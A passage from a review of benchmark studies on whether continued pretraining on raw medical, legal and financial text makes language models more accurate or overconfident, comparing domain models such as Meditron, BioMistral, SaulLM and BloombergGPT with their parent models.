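Jeong and colleagues made the most careful comparison. They tested ten medical models and their parent models on 22 text datasets, 21 of which appear in their tables. Thirteen of these test medical knowledge: MedQA in four-option and five-option versions, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, which draws on research abstracts, and nine MMLU subjects such as anatomy and virology. The other eight use clinicians' notes about patients, with questions such as whether a patient has diabetes or what an abbreviation stands for.

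Small changes to a prompt can change a model's score, so Jeong and colleagues chose a prompt separately for each model and dataset. They randomly generated ten layouts, which differed in punctuation, capitals and labels, and added one of their own. For prompts with three solved examples, they also drew ten sets of examples, which made 110 combinations. They tried these on up to 500 practice questions and used the best one for the test. In the main analysis, the models wrote their answers freely, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the right option and no other.

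To separate real differences from luck, they used the bootstrap. They drew 1,273 questions at random from a 1,273-question test, allowing repeats, and computed the medical model's accuracy minus its parent's. They did this 10,000 times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the differences. They counted a win for the medical model if the whole range was above zero, a loss if the whole range was below zero, and a tie otherwise.

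On knowledge questions with no examples in the prompt, the medical models won 9.0% of the comparisons and lost 34.8%. These figures cover seven models and exclude the three Med42 models because they had already trained on the exams. The table also gives the results when Jeong and colleagues restricted the answers to the option letters.

| Questions | Examples in prompt | Form of answer | Medical model won | Tied | Lost |
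|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | None | Free text | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three | Free text | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge | None | Letters only | 16.9% | 68.5% | 14.6% |
| Medical knowledge | Three | Letters only | 11.2% | 74.2% | 14.6% |
| Clinical notes | None | Free text | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three | Free text | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
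| Clinical notes | None | Letters only | 34.7% | 37.3% | 28.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three | Letters only | 33.3% | 23.3% | 43.3% |

The many ties are only weak evidence that medical text has no effect, because nine of the 13 knowledge tests are MMLU subjects with only 100 to 310 questions. On a 100-question test where exactly one of the two models is right on 20 questions, the difference in their scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the medical model would need a lead of about nine points to win. The losses are harder to attribute to chance, which would produce about two wins and two losses in the 89 comparisons on knowledge questions. With no examples in the prompt, the medical models won 8 and lost 31.

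The worst result, a 56.7% loss rate on clinical notes with three examples in the prompt, is 17 losses in 30 comparisons. It covers fewer datasets than the other results because most of the notes were too long to fit three in a prompt. Only three datasets remained, and two of those are about expanding abbreviations.

These totals mix raw-text training with domain tuning. The four models trained only on raw text (the two Meditron models, BioMistral and BioMedGPT-LM) won 4 of 52 knowledge comparisons with no examples and lost 20. With three examples, they won 6 and lost 26. BioMistral had all ten wins. The Meditron models, which allow the cleanest comparisons with their parent models, won none of their 52 comparisons across the two settings and lost 23.

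### How the prompt and the answer format change the result

Earlier work usually gave every model the same prompt, but a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. On the clinical knowledge questions in MMLU, Clinical Camel did best when the word "Question" stood between asterisks with an equals sign after it. Its parent, Llama 2 70B, did best with the same instruction but with hash signs before the word and a colon after it. When Jeong and colleagues gave both models the prompts they had chosen for Clinical Camel, its share of wins on knowledge questions with three examples rose from 0 to 54.5%, and its share of losses fell from 36.4% to 0.

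They then also dropped the significance test and counted whichever model scored higher as the winner. Across all seven models, with no examples in the prompt, the medical models' win rate rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on knowledge questions and from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes. The rise on knowledge questions overstates the bias a little. Without the test there are almost no ties, so two equally good models would each win about half the time, and 74.2% should be compared with 50%, not 9.0%. The bias is still large, and enough to turn a mostly negative result into a positive one.

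Their own way of choosing prompts also has a weakness, because the MMLU subjects come with only 11 to 33 practice questions. That is very few for picking the best of 110 prompts, so luck must have played a part in the choice. This adds noise to both models' scores, but there is no obvious reason it should favour the parents.

The medical models lost fewer comparisons when the tester took the option letter with the highest probability as the answer, instead of letting the model write freely. On knowledge questions, losses fell from 31 to 13 of the 89 comparisons with no examples, and from 34 to 13 with three. In 13 tests with no examples, Meditron-70B went from no wins and five losses to four wins and three losses. BioMedGPT-LM lost all eight clinical-note comparisons when it wrote freely, often because it refused to answer or produced irrelevant text, but it won four of the eight when restricted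 to letters.

So a good part of what looked like lost medical knowledge was probably trouble giving an answer in the required form. Allowing only letters as answers removed many of the medical models' losses, but most of those losses didn't become wins. Clinical Camel and OpenBioLLM-70B did worse with this restriction on knowledge questions, and Meditron-7B and BioMistral did worse with it on clinical notes. With three examples in the prompt, the medical models' wins on knowledge questions fell from 11 to 10 under the restriction.

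When measuring overconfidence, confidence and accuracy need to come from the same procedure. Suppose a tester takes Meditron-70B's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters, but its accuracy from the answers it writes out. Every badly formatted answer then counts as an error, even when the model gave the right letter the highest probability, and the model appears more overconfident than it is.

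Answer format can also make a medical model look more accurate than it is. With no examples in the prompt, Clinical Camel beat its parent, the untuned Llama 2 70B, in seven of eight clinical-note comparisons, and the first version of Med42 beat the same parent in six. Jeong and colleagues suspect that these results exaggerate the two models' advantage, because both had trained partly on conversations, while Llama 2 70B had little training in answering questions without examples. With three examples in the prompt, Clinical Camel won none of its three comparisons and lost two, though these comparisons excluded the datasets on which it had gained most.

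### After both models have practised on the exam

One way to remove the problem of format is to train both models on the exam's own practice questions before testing them. Jeong and colleagues did this with LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. After this training, the medical models scored an average of 1.6 percentage points higher than their base models on knowledge questions. They did better in 53.8% of the comparisons, tied in 46.2% and did worse in none.

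The models trained only on raw text did best, winning 11 of 16 comparisons. The other three models with knowledge results won 3 of 10. BioMedGPT-LM, which had lost 12 of 13 comparisons with three examples in the prompt, won 3 of 4 after tuning. These models had evidently learned something from medical text that the earlier tests did not show.

Part of the improved win rate comes from the choice of tests. Jeong and colleagues left out the MMLU subjects because each has only five training questions, and the remaining tests have between 500 and 4,183 questions. A gain of one or two points can be statistically significant on the larger tests but would not be on a test of 100 questions. Training on medical text had almost no effect on results for clinical notes, with 90.7% ties and 6.7% wins.

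A 1.6-point gain in accuracy is too small to reduce overconfidence much. It would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy by 1.6 points if confidence stayed the same, and by less if confidence rose too.

An older experiment found the same pattern with somewhat larger gains. In *Beyond Fine-tuning*, Christophe, Raha and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B on 50 billion tokens of medical and biological text, mostly research articles, mixed with 15 billion tokens of general text, and went through the collection four times. Before any instruction tuning, the further-trained models scored below the original models on MedQA throughout this training. The researchers, who work at the company behind Med42, then gave the same medical instruction tuning to models trained with and without the extra text. After that tuning, the extra text raised the MedQA score from 54.3% to 58.4%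 for Mistral 7B and from 62.6% to 67.1% for Mixtral. Averaged over their four exams, the gains were 3.0 and 2.2 points.

This is good evidence that raw medical text can help a model that later gets domain tuning, because the models with and without the extra text were tuned the same way. However, Christophe and colleagues did not test a version with extra general text, and they report no significance tests. The gain also depends on the tuning method. When they added random noise to the model's input representations during tuning, Mistral 7B reached 60.7% on MedQA without any extra medical text, which is higher than its score with the extra text and ordinary tuning. When tuning included the noise, the extra text raised scores by 2.0 points for Mistral 7B and 1.4 for Mixtral.

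### Clinical work and unfamiliar cases

Exam questions test recall, but working with patient records also requires a model to find information in long documents and follow instructions. Medical models have mostly done worse than general ones at this work. In *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, Dada, Koraş and colleagues (2025) compared 12 medical models with their general counterparts on six clinical tasks and reported that 11 of the medical models did worse. The tasks ranged from judging whether a statement follows from a clinical note to assigning diagnosis codes to a discharge summary.

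"Declines in 11 of 12" means that 11 of the 12 models scored lower than their parents on at least one of the six tasks, which is a weaker result than it sounds. Four models scored lower on all six. The one model that improved on every task was a version of BioMistral whose developers had blended its parameters with its parent's. Without this blending, BioMistral averaged 0.3 points higher than its parent on tasks with short inputs and 0.7 points higher on tasks with long ones.

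Dada and colleagues compared their results with the exam gains that developers had reported. Med42-70B gained 2.8 points on the exams but lost 7.6 points on clinical tasks with short inputs and 15.1 on those with long inputs. Meditron-70B, which they tested only on short inputs, gained 3.6 points on exams and lost 4.6 on the clinical tasks. Meditron-7B dropped from 29.5% to 2.4% on the test of whether a statement follows from a note. Guessing among that test's three possible answers would score about 33%, so a score of 2.4% means that the model mostly failed to give a usable answer.

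Other losses had similar causes. Some medical models invented diagnosis codes by counting upward from the previous one, or repeated the same words until the output made no sense. These faults are serious in a clinical tool, but they are weak evidence of how much medicine the model knows. Most of the 12 models had also undergone some form of domain tuning, so the results can't isolate the effect of raw text.

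Training on documents like those in the test doesn't seem to help either. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) used models to check whether reports of clinical trials contained the information they should. BioMistral, Meditron and OpenBioLLM did worse than their general counterparts, even though biomedical models train on similar research articles. Most of the checks require searching the article rather than knowing medicine, and general models were already good at searching. On questions about the critical appraisal of research papers, *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) found mostly insignificant differences between medical models and the models they were built on, except between II-Medical-8B and Qwen3-8B.

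Another worry about exam scores is that medical models may have been trained on the exams, as the Med42 models were. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by using case challenges from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*. In the journal version, *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models* (2025), OpenBioLLM-70B and Llama 3 70B Instruct scored nearly the same on the *JAMA* cases, at 66.4% and 65%. On the *New England Journal* cases, OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30% and Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 64.3%.

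That 34-point loss may come mostly from a difference in tuning, so it isn't a fair measure of medical training. OpenBioLLM-8B started from the untuned Llama 3 8B, but the comparison is with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has Meta's full instruction and preference tuning. The 70-billion-parameter medical model did start from the Instruct version, and those two models score nearly the same.

Newer models give a more mixed result. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) put 63 open-ended questions to ten models, collected five answers to each, and had GPT-4o score them from 0 to 5 against reference answers written or checked by experts. Google's medical model MedGemma-27B scored 4.38 for knowledge and 3.87 for reasoning, compared with 3.94 and 3.51 for the general Gemma 3 of the same size. This is a clear gain, but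 the researchers class MedGemma as a fine-tuned model, so the gain could come from domain tuning rather than raw text.

Two larger medical models in the same test, Med42 and Meditron 3, scored 3.90 for knowledge, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 4.21. This is not a fair test of their medical training, because Llama 3.3 is newer than the Llama models that the two medical models were built from, and Med42 left several questions unanswered. Vishwanath and colleagues compared commercial clinical products with frontier models in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, but those results are even harder to interpret because the products' training is undisclosed.

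### The German gains

Doll and colleagues found the clearest gains from raw medical text. They used an automatic classifier to pick 7.3 million medical pages out of 428 million German web documents, and trained three instruction-tuned general models on these pages. They then tested the models on three medical subjects from a German version of MMLU, 500 machine-translated MedQA questions, and five German tests of general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning.

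| Parent | Medical tests, before | Medical tests, after | Change | Change on non-medical tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 56.3% | +6.6 points | +2.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1% | 64.9% | +5.8 points | +2.1 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9% | 73.5% | +1.6 points | −2.4 points |

Each medical average has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gains of the two smaller models are probably real, but the gain of the 24-billion-parameter model could easily be chance. More than half of Mistral 7B's average gain comes from anatomy, its weakest subject, where its score rose from 42% to 58%. The anatomy test has the fewest questions of the four. On the other three tests, the model gained between 2 and 4.5 points.

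Unlike the developers of the other medical models, Doll and colleagues trained a control model. They trained Qwen with the same settings on a random sample of German web text as large as the medical collection, less than 1% of it medical. Its score on the medical tests rose from 59.1% to 61.7%. Training on the medical collection raised the score by 5.8 points, 3.2 more than the random text did, so nearly half of the gain did not require the medical collection. On MedQA, the model trained on random text scored slightly higher than the one trained on medical text, with 53.2% against 52.6%.

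Doll and colleagues conclude that the medical collection clearly helped. The average favours it by 3.2 points, but the standard error is about two points, so the difference could be due to chance. The control also covers only one of the three parent models, so it is unknown how much of Mistral 7B's larger gain random German text would have produced.

Doll and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-mini to compare longer answers from the parent models with those from medical models blended with their parents. The blended Qwen model beat its parent in 66% of comparisons, but the blended 24-billion-parameter model lost to its parent. The researchers suspect that the blending method suits large models less well, in which case the loss would be due to the blending rather than the medical text.

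### Why weak parents gain more

Added medical training helps mainly when the parent model did badly to begin with. In the tests by Dada and colleagues, almost the only models that improved were those built from the first Mistral 7B Instruct. The next version of Mistral 7B Instruct, without added medical training, outscored both versions of BioMistral on all six clinical tasks. In the tuned comparisons by Jeong and colleagues, three medical models built from Llama 2 and trained on raw text beat their parents 9 times out of 12, while the two OpenBioLLM models, built from Llama 3, did so 3 times out of 8.

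Stronger parent models gain less partly because they have fewer wrong answers left to correct. In the German study, medical text removed about 13% of Mistral 7B's errors and 14% of Qwen's, so the two parents benefited about equally after accounting for their starting scores. But it removed only about 6% of the 24-billion-parameter model's errors, so having fewer errors to correct can't be the whole reason.

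Another likely reason is that recent general models learn little that is new from more training on English medical papers. German medical pages are rarer in general collections, so a small model can still learn both facts and vocabulary from them. The two smaller models in the German study improved on non-medical tests, which suggests that they learned more German. The 24-billion-parameter model gained nothing overall on those tests, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 65% to 54%.

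That fall may also have happened because a strong parent model has learned more in post-training that raw text could undo. An older or weaker assistant has learned less, so new knowledge is more likely to raise its score. If this is right, a medical model's accuracy can stay level while it gains medical knowledge and loses some of the skill it needs to use it.

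## Does more legal or financial text make a model more accurate?

Raw legal and financial text seems to raise accuracy a little, mostly in models that are also trained to answer questions. Developers have reported larger gains, but instructions mixed into the training text, or comparison with a weak model, can explain much of them. Law and finance also have fewer matched pairs of models than medicine, and the best-known financial model, BloombergGPT, was trained from scratch, so it has no parent model to compare it with.

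### The same treatment in three professions

If training on raw text adds knowledge but weakens the skill of using it, the resulting model should score lower than its parent when simply prompted with questions, and higher once both are fine-tuned on the test's format. *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension* (Cheng, Huang and Wei, 2023) found roughly this. The researchers continued pretraining the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the untuned predecessor of Llama 2, to make three versions, one on abstracts of biomedical papers, one on American court opinions, and one on a year of news about more than 7,000 stocks. They tested the parent and each version by prompting alone, and again after fine-tuning on the tests' training questions. The scores below are averages over three to five tests.

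| Profession | Prompted: parent | Prompted: after raw text | Fine-tuned: parent | Fine-tuned: after raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 44.2 | 41.7 | 64.2 | 66.5 |
| Finance | 58.6 | 57.6 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Law | 34.2 | 35.0 | 42.0 | 45.4 |

After fine-tuning, the versions trained on extra text scored 1.0 to 3.4 points higher in all three professions. Jeong and colleagues found a similar gain when they used exam questions to fine-tune medical models and the models they were built from. The medical models scored 1.6 points higher.

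Cheng and colleagues' claim that training on raw text "drastically hurts" a model's ability to answer prompts fits only the biomedical results. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 2.5 points after biomedical training, and a 13-billion-parameter one lost 3.9. The financial version of the smaller model lost one point. The legal version gained 0.8, but its average would have fallen slightly without a test on unfair terms in online contracts, where its score rose from 65.8 to 72.0. GPT-J, an older general model, lost 0.9 points after the same legal training.

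The evidence that the models learned new facts is also modest. Cheng and colleagues built a separate test of factual knowledge from existing datasets. Training on raw text raised the score from 36.5 to 36.9 in biomedicine and from 45.0 to 45.6 in law. They could not build such a test for finance. Part of the gain after fine-tuning may therefore come from learning a profession's language rather than new facts.

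They attribute the lost prompting ability to the lack of variety in text from one profession, which gives the model few examples of the many ways a reply can follow a request. As with the medical models, losing this ability could make a model look more overconfident than it is.

### Rewriting the text as exercises

Cheng and colleagues then tried to keep the knowledge without the loss. They wrote a program that turned parts of each document into exercises and added them after the text. A title became the answer to a request for a summary. A sentence containing "is defined as" became the answer to a question about a definition. Two sentences linked by "Therefore" became a question about whether the first entailed the second, with the answer yes. Each document got about two exercises on average. The full method also included general instructions, which are requests on many subjects with example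 answers.

They tested the ingredients separately, again by prompting alone:

| Extra training data | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the parent) | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Raw text | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Text with exercises | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| General instructions only | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Raw text and general instructions | 44.8 | 61.7 | 34.7 |
| Text with exercises and general instructions | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

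The full recipe beat the parent model by 3.1 points in biomedicine, 4.8 in finance and 4.3 in law. But training on general instructions alone, without any financial or legal text, gave 3.6 of those points in finance and 3.6 in law. Adding raw text to the general instructions made the model worse, by 0.5 points in finance and 3.1 in law. Most of the gain in these two fields therefore came from practice in answering rather than from professional text.

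In biomedicine, by contrast, general instructions alone slightly lowered the average score, and adding the text with exercises then raised it by 4.0 points. But the score on questions from the American medical licensing exam fell from 34.5 for the parent model to 33.1 for the full recipe. The average rose because of other tests, such as answering questions about research abstracts and sorting sentences from clinical-trial reports, which resemble the abstracts the model had trained on.

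Because the exercises come with answers, this method falls between continued pretraining and domain tuning. *TransformLLM* (2024) takes the approach further for law by using a language model, rather than fixed patterns, to rewrite legal text as exercises.

### Legal text and legal instructions in SaulLM

The most detailed accuracy results for legal text are for the SaulLM models. Colombo and colleagues, who developed them, tested them mainly on LegalBench-Instruct, their own revision of a collection of legal reasoning tasks called LegalBench. Small models often answered LegalBench's yes-or-no questions at length, and the scoring program marked these answers wrong even when a person would have accepted them. So Colombo and colleagues removed the solved examples from the prompts and ended each prompt with an instruction on how to format the answer. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages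 a model's accuracy on the questions for each correct answer, so a model that always says "yes" gets 50% on a yes-or-no task.

SaulLM-7B scored 0.38 before instruction tuning and 0.59 after instruction tuning on general material. Mistral-7B-Instruct, Mistral AI's own assistant built from the same base model, scored 0.55. Adding legal instructions to SaulLM-7B's tuning raised its score to 0.61.

The last two points are easier to interpret because both versions started from the same model. They reflect domain tuning plus any effect of training on more examples, whatever the subject. The four-point lead over Mistral's assistant is harder to attribute because the two assistants were tuned differently and SaulLM-7B's legal text was mixed with instructions. Raw legal text may have contributed anywhere from very little to most of the four points.

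The results by task type are some evidence of a real gain in legal knowledge. SaulLM-7B-Instruct beat Mistral's assistant at spotting legal issues, recalling rules, interpreting text and understanding legal rhetoric. It did worse on tasks that require a conclusion, which Colombo and colleagues think depend more on deduction than on knowing the law. On three legal subjects from MMLU, it led by an average of five points, though two of them have only 110 and 120 questions.

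The 54-billion-parameter model allows a cleaner test, because Colombo and colleagues gave the same later tuning to a copy of Mixtral without the extra legal text. The model with the legal text scored about 7% higher after both instruction tuning and preference tuning, with gains in all five task categories. Colombo and colleagues don't make clear whether 7% means percentage points or a relative improvement.

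This is the best evidence that continued pretraining helps in law. But the developers had found that their legal instructions helped more at the end of continued pretraining than during instruction tuning, so some of the 7% may come from early domain tuning.

Mixtral with Colombo and colleagues' tuning but without the legal text also beat Mistral AI's own Mixtral assistant. They credit the legal examples in their tuning data. That is plausible, but Mistral AI has not disclosed how it tuned its assistant, so the two procedures may differ in many other ways. Preference tuning improved SaulLM-54B on most kinds of task. Its score fell on some interpretation tasks, often because the tuned model wrote longer answers that the scoring program could not parse.

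### An outside test of SaulLM

Colombo and colleagues (2024) report that SaulLM-54B beat GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on LegalBench-Instruct. An outside test on a different task was less favourable. In *LAMUS*, Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) asked models to sort sentences from American court opinions into facts, issues, rules, analysis, conclusions and other material. They tried three prompts: instructions only, instructions with solved examples, and instructions that also asked for a justification and a confidence score.

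| Model | Instructions only | With solved examples | With justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4% | 45.8% | 75.9% |
| SaulLM-54B | 67.4% | 64.8% | 72.8% |
| SaulLM-7B | 52.1% | 21.6% | 38.0% |

SaulLM-54B scored two points higher than a general model less than a sixth of its size when the prompt gave only instructions, but three points lower when the prompt asked for a justification. SaulLM-7B did worse than Llama 3 8B with all three prompts.

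The comparison does not isolate the effect of legal training, because neither SaulLM model descends from Llama 3, which is newer than SaulLM-7B's parent. The scores also depend on whether a program could read the answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got exactly 5.41% with every prompt, far below the score expected from guessing among six labels, and Wang and colleagues suspect parsing problems. Such problems could also explain part of SaulLM-7B's 30-point fall when the prompt included examples. The best result in the study, 85.3%, came from tuning Llama 3 8B on 2,585 labelled sentences of the same kind, so for this task a few thousand labels are more useful than billions of tokens of legal text.

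### German statutes turned into questions

*Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (Bashir, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) shows how much domain tuning can achieve without a raw-text stage. The researchers had a language model write questions and answers from sections of the German civil, criminal and social codes and the constitution. In the simple version, GPT-4 wrote a few questions about each passage. The graded version had questions at four levels, starting with what a clause says, then questions in a client's everyday words, then short scenarios, and finally cases that need several sections at once.

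For instance, the civil code's rule that possession passes to the heir became a question from someone whose brother had died, asking whether to wait for a court before touching his belongings. A reviewing model then discarded questions that were repetitive or could not be answered from the statute, leaving 23,905 of 31,777.

Bashir and colleagues tuned two general assistants on each set of questions. They tested the assistants on the civil code and on legal documents from the web, using multiple-choice and open questions. GPT-4.1 graded the answers to the open questions.

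| Model | Tuning questions | Civil code, open | Web documents, open | Civil code, multiple choice | Web documents, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 39.2% | 43.0% | 64.0% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Simple | 37.6% | 35.4% | 64.2% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Graded | 59.2% | 55.4% | 68.2% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 36.8% | 38.7% | 67.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Simple | 46.6% | 41.8% | 67.1% | 66.9% |
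| Gemma 3 12B | Graded | 76.4% | 54.5% | 75.1% | 71.2% |

The graded questions raised every score, by as much as 39.6 points. The simple questions barely changed multiple-choice results and lowered Llama's score on open questions about web documents by 7.6 points. The reviewing model filtered only the graded questions, so the difference could come from the filtering as well as from the levels.

The jump from 36.8% to 76.4% is unlikely to reflect new knowledge of German law, because Bashir and colleagues used different sections of the law for training and testing. In the web-document tests, the prompt also includes the passage that contains the answer. The tuning probably made the models better at using law they had already learned, reading a legal text closely, and answering in the form expected for grading. The multiple-choice gains, which do not depend on a grader, are much smaller, at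 4.2 to 8.1 points.

The tuned Gemma scored slightly higher than GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting on open questions about the civil code, but 23 points lower on open questions about web documents. The study has no version trained on the raw statutes, so it cannot show whether the text alone would have helped.

### BloombergGPT and the general models of its time

Most discussion of financial models still starts from BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg's researchers compared in 2023 with three general models on five public tests and on Bloomberg's own tests. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the public tests to OpenAI's models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*. The scores are accuracy for the questions on earnings reports and F1 for all the other tests. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of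 the right answers that it finds.

| Test | BloombergGPT | GPT-NeoX | OPT-66B | BLOOM-176B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51.1 | 44.6 | 48.7 | 50.3 | 79 | 86 |
| Sentiment toward a company or topic | 75.1 | 50.6 | 51.6 | 53.1 | 78.3 | 88.1 |
| Headlines about gold | 82.2 | 73.2 | 79.4 | 76.5 | 74.8 | 86.0 |
| Names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 61.0 | 57.5 | 55.6 | 51.5 | 56.7 |
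| Questions on earnings reports | 43.4 | 30.1 | 27.9 | 36.3 | 59.9 | 76.5 |

BloombergGPT came first on four of the five financial tests against the three older general models, and a close second on the fifth. It averaged 62.5, and the best of the three, BLOOM, averaged 54.4. But nearly half of BloombergGPT's training text was general, and it also did well outside finance. On general reading comprehension, with questions about Wikipedia passages, school exams and news stories, it scored 61.2 and OPT-66B scored 50.2. That 11-point lead is larger than its 9.5-point lead over OPT on the financial tests. Financial text is unlikely to be the reason BloombergGPT did better than OPT on general reading comprehension.

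Cheng and colleagues' results suggest the same. They ran plain LLaMA-7B on the same five financial tests, with similar prompts, and it averaged 58.6. LLaMA-7B is a general model about a seventh of BloombergGPT's size, with no extra financial training. It still beat all three models that Bloomberg compared with BloombergGPT, and scored about halfway between BLOOM and BloombergGPT.

BloombergGPT has much larger leads on Bloomberg's internal tests. When models had to judge whether a news story was good or bad for investors' confidence in a company, BloombergGPT scored 79.6 and the general models scored between 14 and 21. Random guessing among the three labels would score at least 33, so the general models apparently did not learn from the five examples in the prompt how Bloomberg uses the labels. Bloomberg's researchers note that BloombergGPT's training text had probably included the test documents,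 without their labels. The general models handled the task better on social media posts about companies, and the best of them scored within about a point of BloombergGPT.

The most convincing evidence of financial knowledge comes from a test that requires models to give the stock ticker of each company in a document, such as AAPL for Apple. BLOOM was 2.2 points ahead of BloombergGPT at finding names alone in Bloomberg's documents, but BloombergGPT was 19.4 points ahead when the models had to supply the tickers. One would expect this from a model trained on hundreds of billions of words about listed companies. However, OPT-66B was only six points behind BloombergGPT on the same test, so the size of the advantage depends a good deal on the model it is compared with.

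### BloombergGPT beside ChatGPT and GPT-4

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five public tests, with a 33-point lead on questions about earnings reports, which require arithmetic over tables. ChatGPT beat BloombergGPT on three. BloombergGPT did better than ChatGPT on headlines about gold, and better than both models on names in financial agreements.

These two successes are also weak evidence that financial text helps. OPT-66B and BLOOM beat ChatGPT on the headlines too. On names, GPT-NeoX did as well as BloombergGPT, and OPT-66B also beat GPT-4. Li and colleagues suggest that training from human feedback was not designed to improve this sort of labelling, which would explain why older, untuned models did well at it. The names test also has only 98 samples. A simple statistical labeller scored 82.7 on it after training on similar agreements, far better than any language model, but only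 17.2 after training on general data.

GPT-4's wins are just as hard to attribute. It differs from BloombergGPT in size and in the amount and age of its general training text, and it had instruction and preference tuning, which BloombergGPT did not. OpenAI has published few details about any of these. Li and colleagues mention size as a possible reason for the result. They also took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper instead of running the model, so small differences in prompts and test samples may remain. The other differences outweighed whatever the financial text contributed, but the text may still have helped.

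### Financial models that have a parent

FinPythia's developers made it by continuing to pretrain Pythia, an open general model, on financial text. *Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models* (2023) compares the two models with five solved examples in each prompt and reports that the extra text improved performance on financial tasks. FinPythia had also gained information about financial events after 2021 that Pythia lacked. The improvement contrasts with the one-point loss that Cheng and colleagues found, though the solved examples may have helped by showing the model what kind of answer to give. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) also studies training on raw financial text, but it measures how well a model predicts company filings, which can improve without any change in how often the model answers questions correctly.

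In *Demystifying Domain-adaptive Post-training for Financial LLMs*, Ke and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of different training stages. They use "post-training" broadly, to include continued pretraining, and conclude that each stage improves different abilities. Their final recipe trains a model on raw financial text and instructions at the same time, then applies preference tuning with feedback on both the steps of an answer and its result. This is consistent with the findings of Cheng and colleagues, whose full recipe also combined professional text with instructions. Because the finished model, Llama-Fin, was trained on both together, its results can't isolate the effect of raw text.

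Recent financial models rely more on domain tuning, and its results vary widely even between models built from the same base model. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find errors in financial documents. They collected 973 mostly Chinese documents published after February 2025, too recent for the models to have trained on, and used GPT-4o to insert 4,123 errors, which people then checked. Some errors, such as a date of April 31, take only general knowledge to spot. Others involve a misused financial term, or a growth figure that contradicts a table elsewhere in the document. DianJin-R1-7B and Fin-R1 are financial models made from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while Qwen3-8B is a newer general model.

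| Model | General errors (F1) | Financial knowledge errors (F1) | Financial reasoning errors (F1) | Overall (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.7 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 18.7 | 17.2 | 8.7 | 15.8 |
| Fin-R1 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 24.9 | 18.1 | 8.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 47.6 | 38.6 | 28.0 | 40.0 |

DianJin-R1-7B scored six points higher overall than its parent, while Fin-R1 scored almost seven points lower than its parent. DianJin's gain was largest on errors of financial knowledge, where the share of its reports that were correct rose from 13% to 36%. That suggests it learned something about finance. But its developers also trained it to reason before answering, and turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B added 22.6 points on the same test without any financial training. Both financial models scored far below Qwen3-8B,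 a newer general model.

Training on the task itself worked better. He and colleagues tuned Qwen3-14B on errors they had inserted in the same way as those in the test, and its overall score rose from 43.2 to 53.9. But its scores on other financial tasks, which were multiple-choice questions, translation, classification, relation extraction and writing, changed by about two points or less, some up and some down.

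*Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow financial dataset can improve a model on some financial tasks while making it worse at others it could already do. Blending the tuned model's parameters with the starting model's recovered part of the loss, as did self-distillation, which uses a model's own outputs as training answers.

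## Does further training on raw domain text make a model overconfident?

The few published measurements don't show that raw medical text makes a model more overconfident. The closest test compared BioMistral with its parent model and found that BioMistral had slightly lower calibration error in most languages. But that test didn't measure whether either model was overconfident or underconfident, and a later study found that BioMistral looks better or worse calibrated than a similar general model depending on how confidence is calculated. There appear to be no such comparisons for law or finance.

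### BioMistral and its parent

Labrak and colleagues made BioMistral by training an assistant, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, on papers from PubMed Central. They gave both models ten sets of multiple-choice questions in English, with three solved examples in each prompt. BioMistral scored higher on eight of the ten sets, but its average score was lower (50.3% against 51.2%).

BioMistral's average is lower than its parent's because of one test, PubMedQA, which asks yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts. The parent answered 72.2% correctly and BioMistral 37.6%. On the other nine tests, BioMistral averaged 51.7% and its parent 48.9%. Labrak and colleagues suspect that BioMistral's score dropped because the three answers were not equally common.

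BioMistral could probably still interpret abstracts. Compressing it by rounding its parameters to four bits raised its PubMedQA score to 61.7% with one rounding method and lowered it to 22.4% with another, although neither method could have added knowledge. After both models had trained on practice questions, BioMistral scored 77.5% on PubMedQA and its parent model scored 75.7%.

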